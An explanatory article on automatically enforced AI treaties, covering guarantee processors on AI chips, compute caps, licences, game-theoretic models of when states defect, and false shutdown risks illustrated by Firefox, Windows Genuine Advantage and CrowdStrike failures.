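# Rigidity, false triggers and exit rights in automatically enforced AI agreements

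## What is an automatically enforced AI agreement?

An automatically enforced AI agreement is an agreement between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence. A device or program enforces the limits, and no official decides in each case whether to apply them. In the designs engineers have worked out so far, the device sits next to the AI chip. If a laboratory tried to train a forbidden model, its chips would stop partway through. In conventional arms control, inspectors or satellites find signs of a violation, and governments then argue about what the signs mean and what to do. Lawyers call the power to decide case by case whether a rule applies "discretion".

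No automatically enforced AI agreement is in effect, so the evidence about AI consists of chip designs, draft treaties and simple models of how states might behave. Evidence on what people lose when they hand a decision to a mechanism comes mostly from older cases, such as nuclear strategy and fixed exchange rates.

### Why the limits attach to chips

Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised processors in a data centre. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The count is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, but a machine can measure it, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that it has become an important part of both American and European AI regulation. A compute limit caps the number of FLOP that any single training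 run may use, for example at $10^{26}$. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which reviews treaty proposals, points out that a treaty could also cap speed, in FLOP per second.

Chips suit automatic enforcement because few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. States with influence over those factories could require every new AI chip to carry a given device. The approach weakens if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, because the treaty then has to set a lower limit, which more actors can break, and cover facilities that are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for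 hidden chips to fail before the controls on known chips do.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first part of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller component called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it has access to the data and instructions that go in and out. It can also encrypt data and sign it cryptographically, which lets anyone else check that a message came from a genuine device.

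The enclosure protects this arrangement from the chip's owner. If someone cuts into it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys that the device needs to sign anything. A stricter version would also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an early guarantee processor is the network card that links a chip to the rest of the data centre, because traffic between groups of chips already passes through it and outside firms can make a replacement. The design would be open source, so that rival states could check it for backdoors.

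A guarantee processor has access only to a computation. Chips that search software for security holes do the same arithmetic whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them.

### Who decides

The same hardware can serve very different political arrangements. In the most modest one, it only produces evidence. The owner of the chips proves a claim to someone else, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computation, and the device signs the claim without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a verification-based agreement that works this way. The chips would not stop a state from breaking the rules, but the other states would notice that the proof was missing and decide whether to retaliate, most likely by ceasing to comply themselves.

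In a ruleset-based agreement, each chip enforces a set of machine-readable rules, called a ruleset, on its own user. The ruleset is generally the same for everyone. Chips accept a new one only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, have signed it, so a government cannot exempt its chips on its own. Aarne and Petrie count this among the main attractions of such an agreement. They add that a state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without the enforcement device, and that the other states would have time to react.

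Under discretionary enforcement, an authority decides whether a chip may operate. It usually does this through an operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip stops or restricts itself. The chip's owner could block a stop signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. With a licence, the chip stops by default, so the authority can turn it off by declining to renew. The authority can single out one company this way, and it can act on facts that no chip could detect, such as a failed audit. It can also abuse this power, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting chips accept a licence from any one of several major states. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips were shut off.

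Licences are only partly discretionary. An official decides whether to renew a licence, but if the official does nothing, the chip automatically stops on the set date.

Petrie and colleagues also describe an option between verification and an imposed ruleset, called a binding commitment. Owners place a rule on their own chips that they cannot remove for a fixed time, and other parties can check that the rule is there. Two rival states could trade such commitments without creating a common rule-making body. They could take turns binding a portion of their chips, so that neither had to bind all its chips first. Each could also promise to renew well before expiry, so that a missed renewal would give the other side some warning.

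Designers must also decide what a chip does once its licence or ruleset has expired. It might lock down and do no work, or it might fall back on a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of computations that the chip always allows. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It could permit any computation on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and whose outside connections are too slow for it to join a larger one. It could also permit running particular models that authorities had signed as safe. But nobody can reliably force owners to update a baseline, so a loophole in it may stay open permanently. It is also hard to decide how much a baseline should allow, because a generous one would undercut the agreement and a very restrictive one would be almost the same as none.

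### A training run reaches the limit

Suppose a ruleset caps training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP and a developer tries to exceed the cap. Petrie and Aarne have sketched how the chips would count the operations in a run.

Before the run, the operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. Each guarantee processor generates a new session number and sets its counter to zero. As the chip works, the processor counts the operations, using the chip's own performance counters, the code it executes or its power consumption.

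One chip's count is not enough, because a large run spreads over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. So the data that a chip sends out travels with a log, which lists every chip whose work could have contributed to the data and the number of operations each had performed. The processor at the receiving end merges this log with its own. It adds any chip that was missing and, where a chip appears in both, keeps the higher figure. If $c_i$ is the highest count on record for chip $i$, the computation behind a result is

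$$C = \sum_i c_i .$$

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the tally would come to 5,000. Separate entries record 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The log stays small, at roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips.

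Late in the run, $C$ is just under $10^{26}$. The next step would combine intermediate results from two groups of chips, and the total in the merged log would exceed the cap. The guarantee processor blocks the operation, and the run halts without anyone examining the model, judging whether it is dangerous or signing an order.

An obvious way around the cap is to save the half-trained model, restart with the counters at zero, and load the saved model as ordinary training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have the processor record a digital fingerprint of all data from outside. Large amounts could enter only after a long wait or if a human auditor had vouched for them, so some human judgement would remain. With a three-month wait, they estimate, a developer would need ten restarts and at least thirty months to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP. A subtler way around the cap is to train several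 networks, each under the cap, and send every question to whichever network handles it best. Petrie and colleagues concede that the chips would have no straightforward way to detect this, though they expect the smaller networks to perform worse than one large one.

### How much of this exists

The idea began with David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the overview with three others. In his original design, chips would have enforced an agreed ruleset entirely by themselves, free of software bugs and impervious to tampering, without ever reporting to anyone. The ruleset would also have restricted future rulesets, so that no later update could allow the chips to be used for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of this design infeasible for at least the first versions.

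Some of their reasons are technical. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and nobody can yet define most safety properties of an advanced model precisely enough for a device to test them while its owner tries to cheat. A system that reports to no one would also have to be nearly flawless, and engineers cannot justify that much trust in hardware before it has been widely used. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, which would require a register of who owns which chips and where they are, so much of the promised privacy would be lost. To restrict future updates, engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language and enforce the definitions in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Other reasons are political. States might see a binding ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and whoever held the power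 to set the rules might refuse to limit that power. The authors concluded that devices set up for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, would probably serve the spirit of the original better.

These objections are weaker against a plain compute limit than against the rest of the scheme, because counting operations requires no theory of intent or safety. The objection about trust still applies in full, because a device that halts a country's largest computations has to work correctly nearly all the time, and nobody has run one at scale.

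In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned one existing prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use. They outlined a programme of $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system. If integration with existing hardware proved easy, they thought deployment could follow in two to four years. If manufacturers had to design the device into new chips, they estimated that those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Treaty drafters have relied on people at least as much as on devices. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licences that a chip's firmware would check.

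The closest legislation to an automatically enforced AI agreement is the US Chip Security Act, a bill that targets smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The bill dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It was not yet law in mid-November, when *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) described it as one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them. Inspections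 or an electronic location check would qualify.

In the electronic version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips and says the bill does not call for the kill switches Nvidia objects to. The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

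Even if it passes, the Act would introduce verification but not automatic enforcement. The clauses Rehman quotes don't cap computation or make a chip stop. When a check fails, the Commerce Department receives a report, and officials decide what to do.

Unlike a guarantee processor, those officials can look into an alarm and discover that a sensor broke or a log was corrupt. The processor acts without investigating, so it may produce a false trigger, meaning enforcement when no violation took place. Officials can also notice that a rule written for an earlier generation of technology now forbids something harmless or permits something dangerous, and look for a way around it. The processor applies its ruleset as written until enough states sign a new one, which is the problem of rigidity. Automatic enforcement also restricts exit. A government that wants to leave an ordinary treaty, lawfully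 or not, can tell its officials to stop carrying it out. If chips carry it out, that instruction has no effect, and the government has to seek the other parties' consent, build new chips or break the device.

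## Why would states want enforcement that no official can stop?

A government that gives up discretion may badly want it back later, so it needs a good reason to agree. The usual reason is that its rivals cannot rely on a promise it remains free to break. A government may sincerely promise to limit AI development, but two years later it may have new leaders or be close to a breakthrough, and keeping the promise may no longer be in its interest. Its rivals can foresee this, so they discount the promise and keep their own programmes going as insurance. Economists who study central banks call a closely related problem time inconsistency.

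### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would do better to settle beforehand. One reason is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a certain deal to fighting, but they cannot reach it because at least one would have an incentive to break it.

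Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. An effective sheriff would let them leave each other alone, but without one, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. They can't rely on punishing a cheat next time, as traders who expect to meet again can, because the victim may be dead.

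Fearon's model of preventive war is closer to the situation in AI. State A is growing stronger, and state B must decide whether to attack before that happens. Let $p_1$ be A's chance of winning a war now, $p_2$ its chance once it has grown, $c_B$ the cost of war to B, and $\delta$ the weight (between 0 and 1) that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. B attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2 .$$

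A made-up example shows why. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth $5 - 1 = 4$ to each state, so both would prefer a permanent even split, which is worth 5. But once A is stronger, it can demand nine-tenths of the prize, because B would concede that much rather than fight. Even if A gives B the entire prize in the first period, B can expect only 1.9 from peace, so it attacks.

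The distrust in this example comes from the states' situation, not from any misunderstanding of each other's motives, and better diplomacy would not remove it. Fearon sees some of this logic in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had become stronger. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself.

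*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. A state that is pulling ahead cannot easily promise not to use its lead. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that if either country slows its own development while believing that the other is secretly advancing, it has every reason to defect. The promises these two governments have made so far do little to address these problems. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither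 side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

No authority above states can enforce their agreements, and a limit built into chips is an attempt to fill that gap. Aarne and Petrie worry that states that are militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their forces while they still have the advantage. If no ruleset could change without such a state's signature, the state would have a lasting say over the technology and less reason to use force early.

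### What automation adds

One advantage is speed. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that detecting a violation might take several days. By then, AI systems that improve AI might have finished their work, or the violator might have copied out its model before losing its data centres. A chip that blocks a forbidden step acts before there is anything to copy, if it can detect the violation.

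Automated enforcement could also treat states more equally. An official may overlook an ally's violation and pursue a rival's, whereas a ruleset applies the same cap to both. But the people who write the ruleset could still build a bias into it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority able to change the rules could slow down a type of chip that one country mainly uses, which is why they expect major states to insist on a veto. Even an equal cap on each training run would let the country with more chips use its remaining chips for AI-assisted research.

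Under a verification-based agreement, a state must also decide to punish a violation, and retaliating may hurt it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. If one catches the other secretly advancing, it can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting recovers some strategic control, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. With Gan's baseline values, the gain is 1.2 and the cost 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

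Gan then applies the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At those odds the leader would rather tolerate a breach than join the race, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable. This is a strong argument for automation, because retaliation may be least believable where the danger is greatest, and a chip that enforces a cap does not depend on anyone's willingness to retaliate. The nuclear strategists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn studied a similar problem with threats that a leader would not want to carry out.

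Finally, a state cannot abandon a ruleset overnight, whereas it could abandon verification by refusing to provide proof. The ruleset also binds chips that a government has smuggled away or reported missing, while verification needs someone who can be pressed to answer for them. This guarantee does not cover older chips that lack the device. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

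### A model of when an agreement holds

Aarne and Petrie use a small game-theoretic model to ask when a state would break an AI agreement. Two rival blocs have already joined. Each can keep to the rules or secretly violate them, and once one side detects a violation, both abandon the agreement and race. The model has four quantities:

- $U(C)$ is the value of continued cooperation, with the present balance of power intact. It is set at 1, as the unit for everything else.
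- $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it equals 2, a state values dominance twice as highly as cooperation.
- $P(\text{doom})$ is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- $P(W \mid D)$ is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect. Between equals it is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the defector can build a lead in secret.

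Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The defector therefore gains something only if the race does not end in catastrophe and it also wins. Cooperation is stable when the expected value of defecting is below the value of cooperating:

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1 .$$

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, $U(W)$ is 1.5 and $P(\text{doom})$ is 0.1. Dividing 1 by $1.5 \times 0.9$ gives about 0.74, so a state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning for defection to be worthwhile. They think fast detection could make it very unlikely that a state would have such odds.

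Aarne and Petrie base the 10 percent risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. That estimate allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, so the risk without coordination should be higher. They have much less evidence for setting $U(W)$ at 1.5. It would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if states cared only about keeping what they have. Aarne and Petrie chose a value in between.

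The result is sensitive to that choice. The table gives the chance of winning above which defection pays.

| $U(W)$ | $P(\text{doom}) = 0.05$ | $P(\text{doom}) = 0.1$ | $P(\text{doom}) = 0.33$ | $P(\text{doom}) = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 | always stable |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 | always stable |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

At $U(W) = 2$ and a 10 percent risk, the threshold drops to 0.56, so a small head start would make defection worthwhile. Raising the risk to 33 percent brings the threshold back to about 0.75. At $U(W) = 3$ and a 10 percent risk, the threshold is below one half. Even instant detection would not sustain that agreement, because a state with an even chance of winning an open race would prefer to race.

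If the risk is high enough, defection never pays, even for a state that is certain to win. Setting $P(W \mid D)$ to 1 in the inequality shows that this happens when

$$P(\text{doom}) > 1 - \frac{1}{U(W)} .$$

Aarne and Petrie's appendix gives the level as $1/U(W)$, which does not follow from their inequality. The printed level is correct only at $U(W) = 2$. At 1.5 it is 0.67 instead of 0.33, which is needlessly strict. The error is more serious above 2. At $U(W) = 3$, an agreement would count as safe at any risk above 0.33, although the correct level is 0.67. The mistake does not affect the main example.

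The same reasoning applies to joining an agreement, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, though in their main example it would not, because 80 percent is above the threshold. With $U(W)$ still at 1.5, the leader would join only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was about 17 percent or more, or if the other side offered concessions that made cooperation worth more to it.

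### Verification may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement will last longer if states can leave it suddenly, at least where verification alone would deal with the underlying danger. Their reasoning depends on $P(W \mid D)$, the advantage of defecting first.

Under verification, states' chips are unrestricted, so a state can stop complying as soon as it detects a violation, and the defector has little time to build a lead. Under a ruleset, a state that wants to defect must first find a way around the devices, perhaps through years of secret work. When it succeeds, its rivals' chips are still restricted, and the rivals have to work out how to disable those restrictions while the defector is already training forbidden models.

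In a one-sided failure, one party escapes the device while the others remain bound by it. Tampering with chips one by one would be slow and limited in scale, but a software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once. If the state that found the flaw also had a veto over the ruleset, it could refuse to sign any change that would release the others. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make a ruleset unacceptable to many major states.

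Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defector would win 55 percent of the time under verification and 85 percent of the time under a ruleset it had learned to evade. With the values of the main example, defection would be worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.15 in the second, so it would beat cooperation only in the second case.

A slow response to a breach could make a pause harder to support. In the baseline case of Gan's model, both countries can support a pause through month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately after it detects a breach. The limit falls to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month and to month 10.9 if it takes two. Gan does not model chips with rulesets, but a state that first had to free its own chips would face the same kind of delay. Under verification, officials who took two months to decide on a response would also cause a two-month delay, so the advantage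 of verification depends on governments being ready to act.

### When automatic rules would do better

Every participant keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, which let it respond at once if another state cheats but are also the main weakness of verification. If the agreement collapsed, all participants could start using these chips for forbidden training the same day, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than if no agreement had existed. A ruleset that still worked after the collapse would keep the chips from being used this way.

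Aarne and Petrie notice that this danger might itself deter defectors. With $U(W)$ at 1.5, raising $P(\text{doom})$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts the threshold for defection from 0.74 to 0.95. The same increase also triples the chance of catastrophe if the agreement fails anyway, for example because a government misjudges its odds.

Plan A is meant to keep verification while removing the stockpile. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, mentions kill switches controlled by the rival. It also mentions putting data centres in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Someone would still have to decide to use the switch or order the attack.

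Automatic rules also have the advantage if a brief breach could be decisive. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie reasoned that with verification close to real time, a violator would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible. Forethought, responding to Plan A more than a year later, takes seriously the possibility that a delay of days would be too long. Gan estimates that a follower that secretly breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. After two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because the stock of chips has kept growing while their owners observed the pause.

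The time is even shorter between equals, since any secret progress immediately puts the violator ahead. If a six-month lead were decisive, neither country in Gan's baseline example would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. If a decisive lead took twelve months, the agreement could last until month 12.4. These figures depend on assumed costs and an assumed pace of progress, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The choice between verification and automatic rules therefore depends heavily on how quickly a hidden programme could turn computing power into a decisive advantage, and no one has observed such a programme.

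The comparison in Aarne and Petrie's model also leaves out the chance that an attempt to evade the devices fails, and that chance favours rulesets. Suppose that in the invented case above, where successful evasion is worth 1.15, only one attempt in ten succeeds and the rest are exposed. A penalty worth less than 2 percent of the value of cooperation would then be enough to make an attempt unattractive. A ruleset could therefore be quite stable even though successful evasion would be disastrous for everyone else. But nobody knows the real odds, because engineers have not yet built the devices.

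### How much the model leaves out

Its most questionable assumption is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If $U(L)$ is the value of losing the race and surviving, the condition becomes

$$(1-P(\text{doom}))\,[\,U(W)\,P(W \mid D) + U(L)\,(1-P(W \mid D))\,] < 1 .$$

Setting $U(L)$ at one third lowers the threshold in the main example from 0.74 to 0.67, because the defector now loses less if the gamble fails. Gan separates survival from control, giving survival a value of 1 and full control an additional 4. A country that survives and shares control equally therefore gets 3, a winner gets 5 and a loser gets 1. With those proportions and the risk still at 10 percent, Aarne and Petrie's model gives a threshold of only 0.58. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival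 and control, and the same is true of most numbers in this debate.

How much a state could gain by winning is just as uncertain. Fearon has since argued that advanced AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If so, a state that won the race would still face rivals able to destroy it, which would keep $U(W)$ low. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic and defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, a state that pauses alone always loses ground, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The formula omits catastrophe because the paper treats domination as an immediate threat and loss of control as a later one.

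When Aarne and Petrie's inequality holds, the game is instead a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with a pure stag hunt, since they could simply talk. On that view, automatic enforcement matters most where the inequality would fail under verification, and a ruleset would help there only if it made successful defection rarer or less rewarding. Each government also acts on its own estimate of the danger, so a government that thinks the risk is negligible could make the agreement unstable, however worried the other is.

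The model also treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed. A defector with a very large lead could give up some of it to slow down and work on safety, which would make defection more attractive than the inequality implies. The model allows only two actions, cooperating and defecting, and the agreement collapses once anyone detects a defection. Real governments would have to interpret ambiguous behaviour, such as a refused inspection or private research into the devices' weaknesses. Gan's model avoids that difficulty by assuming that every reported breach is real, but Gan acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder.

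## How could such a system shut things down by mistake?

Because owners can block a stop signal, Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires. A chip that depends on one has to be fail-closed, meaning it stops working when something breaks. If it were fail-open and carried on instead, an owner could keep forbidden chips running by blocking renewals. So the chip has to stop whenever it doesn't receive a valid renewal, whether a government refused to sign it, an official forgot, or the file was damaged on the way.

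### How a renewal can fail

Petrie and Aarne published sample code for approving updates to the guarantee processor. The code checks each signature and counts the valid ones from different authorised signers. It approves the update if there are enough and otherwise returns "False", so a corrupted signature has the same effect as a refused one.

Under their licensing scheme, a chip also stops if its licence requires a newer software version than the one installed, so an operator with an otherwise valid licence can lose the use of a data centre by missing an update. Licences can be delivered by any means, including a physical disk, so a chip needs no internet connection.

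Short licences let an authority act sooner, but they also give engineers less time to repair a fault. Suppose a fault stops all renewals for two days, operators renew only on the last day of a licence, and expiry dates are spread evenly. About 2 percent of chips would stop working under 90-day licences, compared with 29 percent under weekly licences. If operators renewed 90-day licences 30 days early, no chips would stop, but a violator could keep using its chips for at least 30 days after the authority decided to cut it off.

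Spacing out expiry dates evenly helps only with licences, because a ruleset has one expiry date for everybody. If it were not replaced in time, every chip would stop at once.

### An expired certificate

Mozilla's Firefox browser had this kind of failure in May 2019. Firefox runs add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if Mozilla has signed them. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that a master key, kept offline, signs a new intermediate certificate every few years, and that Firefox relies on this certificate to verify add-ons. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May. Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, so they failed for some people immediately and for others much later.

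A quick patch first made browsers skip the check, which spared users whose add-ons had not yet failed. A lasting repair needed a new certificate, and an engineer had to drive to the place where Mozilla stored the master key. The team then issued the wrong certificate a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla shipped a working version in under nine hours, and most users had it six to twelve hours later. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons, and the last fix went out on 24 May.

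Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire, and Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019) found that it had already generated a replacement. The engineers who ran the signing system saw no urgency because they thought Firefox ignored expiry dates. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) explains that the company had switched off date checks for one type of certificate after an earlier incident, which caused confusion about the other type. The testers had never run the browser with its clock set forward.

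Better planning helped the next time, though not completely. The system's root certificate was due to expire on 14 March 2025, and Mozilla warned users in *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* to update before then. Five days after the expiry, Mozilla added that a bug was affecting some older extensions even on updated browsers.

Mozilla could do all of this on its own authority. Under a ruleset that several states must sign, an emergency repair would need signatures from several governments, some of which might wonder whether the emergency was real. A patch that made chips skip a check would look exactly like an attempt to escape the agreement.

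### Faulty software

Making the device fail-open would not prevent every mistaken shutdown. In August 2007 Microsoft's anti-piracy service, Windows Genuine Advantage, began to reject legitimate copies of Windows. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that someone had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. Microsoft had designed the service to fail open, so every copy would have passed if the servers had been unreachable, but they were running and returned the wrong result.

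The mistake disabled some features, including part of the built-in security software, and displayed a notice that the copy of Windows was not genuine. Microsoft removed the faulty code in less than thirty minutes and assumed the problem was solved, but one of the two affected services was still failing and nobody was monitoring it closely enough to notice. eWEEK's *Vista Validation Woes Caused by Preproduction Code* reports that this second failure lasted about 20 hours, and Microsoft put the number of affected systems at fewer than 12,000. A reader commenting on Microsoft's post asked why the company had not disconnected the servers, since every copy would then have passed.

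A much larger failure followed an update from the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company sent out a configuration file that made the program look for data that did not exist, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand and delete the file. After about ten days, 99 percent of the affected software was back online.

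Companies usually limit the risk of a faulty update by sending it to a few machines first and restoring the old version if something breaks. Both precautions are harder under an AI agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one state secretly installs a new ruleset later than the others, it alone can still do what the new rules forbid, so states may insist on updating together. They also assume that chips will block a return to an earlier version, because owners could otherwise go back to looser rules. Replacing a faulty update would then require a newer one signed by every state whose signature a rule change requires.

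One safeguard is to give each chip three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and let the majority decide, so that a defect in one would do no harm. But all three would run the same instructions, so an error in the rules would produce the same wrong result in each. Petrie and Aarne also note that adding processors may make it easier to sabotage a chip by compromising just one of them, which is a danger if the chip stops at any disagreement.

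### Clocks, networks and sensors

Errors can also come from the measurements a device relies on. If a chip's clock runs fast, its licence ends early. Designers could count the chip's working cycles instead of using a clock, but then an owner could leave chips idle and save up their allowance for later.

Location checks depend on how long signals take to cross the network. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that a sudden change in the delay may mean that someone has moved the chip. New connections in the data centre or rerouted internet traffic can also change the delay. IAPS treats such a change as a reason to investigate. It also describes a stricter option, in which a chip stops if it cannot verify its location, and a milder one, in which the chip's connections slow down until the owner explains.

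Tamper sensors pose a different problem, because a false alarm may do permanent damage. The enclosure around the chip could contain sensors for temperature, radiation, voltage and laser light. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting each of many sensors trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But each additional sensor is another possible source of false alarms. In the stricter designs, the response destroys the chip, perhaps with a surge of voltage or a small charge of reactive material, and a later signature can't restore it.

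### Permitted work that looks forbidden

The simplest rule, a cap on the operations in one training run, leaves little room for interpretation. But Petrie and Aarne's counting method overcounts, because it includes all computation that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. The log could show two separate projects that exchanged data as one large run.

Checking other rules takes more guesswork. For example, a device could check whether chips are doing a forbidden type of training by looking for typical patterns in power use, memory and communication. Petrie and Aarne expect such a classifier to make errors in both directions. They also think these errors may be difficult to correct, because a developer whose permitted work has set off an alarm may have to reveal trade secrets to prove its innocence. The developer might instead build a small, harmless program that triggers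 the same false alarm. That would show that the classifier can be wrong, but not what the developer had been running.

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it fires, if violations are rare. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that an agreement covers 1,000 sites, that a device checks each site once a day, and that one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm. The number of false triggers per year is

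$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 365}{100{,}000} = 3.65 .$$

Suppose also that one real violation happens every five years and that the device catches 90 percent of violations. It then produces $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ true triggers a year. The share of triggers that are real is

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 3.65} \approx 0.047 ,$$

or less than 5 percent. About twenty of every twenty-one shutdowns would hit someone who had done nothing wrong.

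This doesn't settle whether the device should act, because missing a violation may be far worse than stopping an innocent laboratory. Let $p$ be the probability that a violation has really happened, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a mistaken shutdown and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of letting a violation continue. Shutting down has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Shutting down is the cheaper choice when

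$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}} .$$

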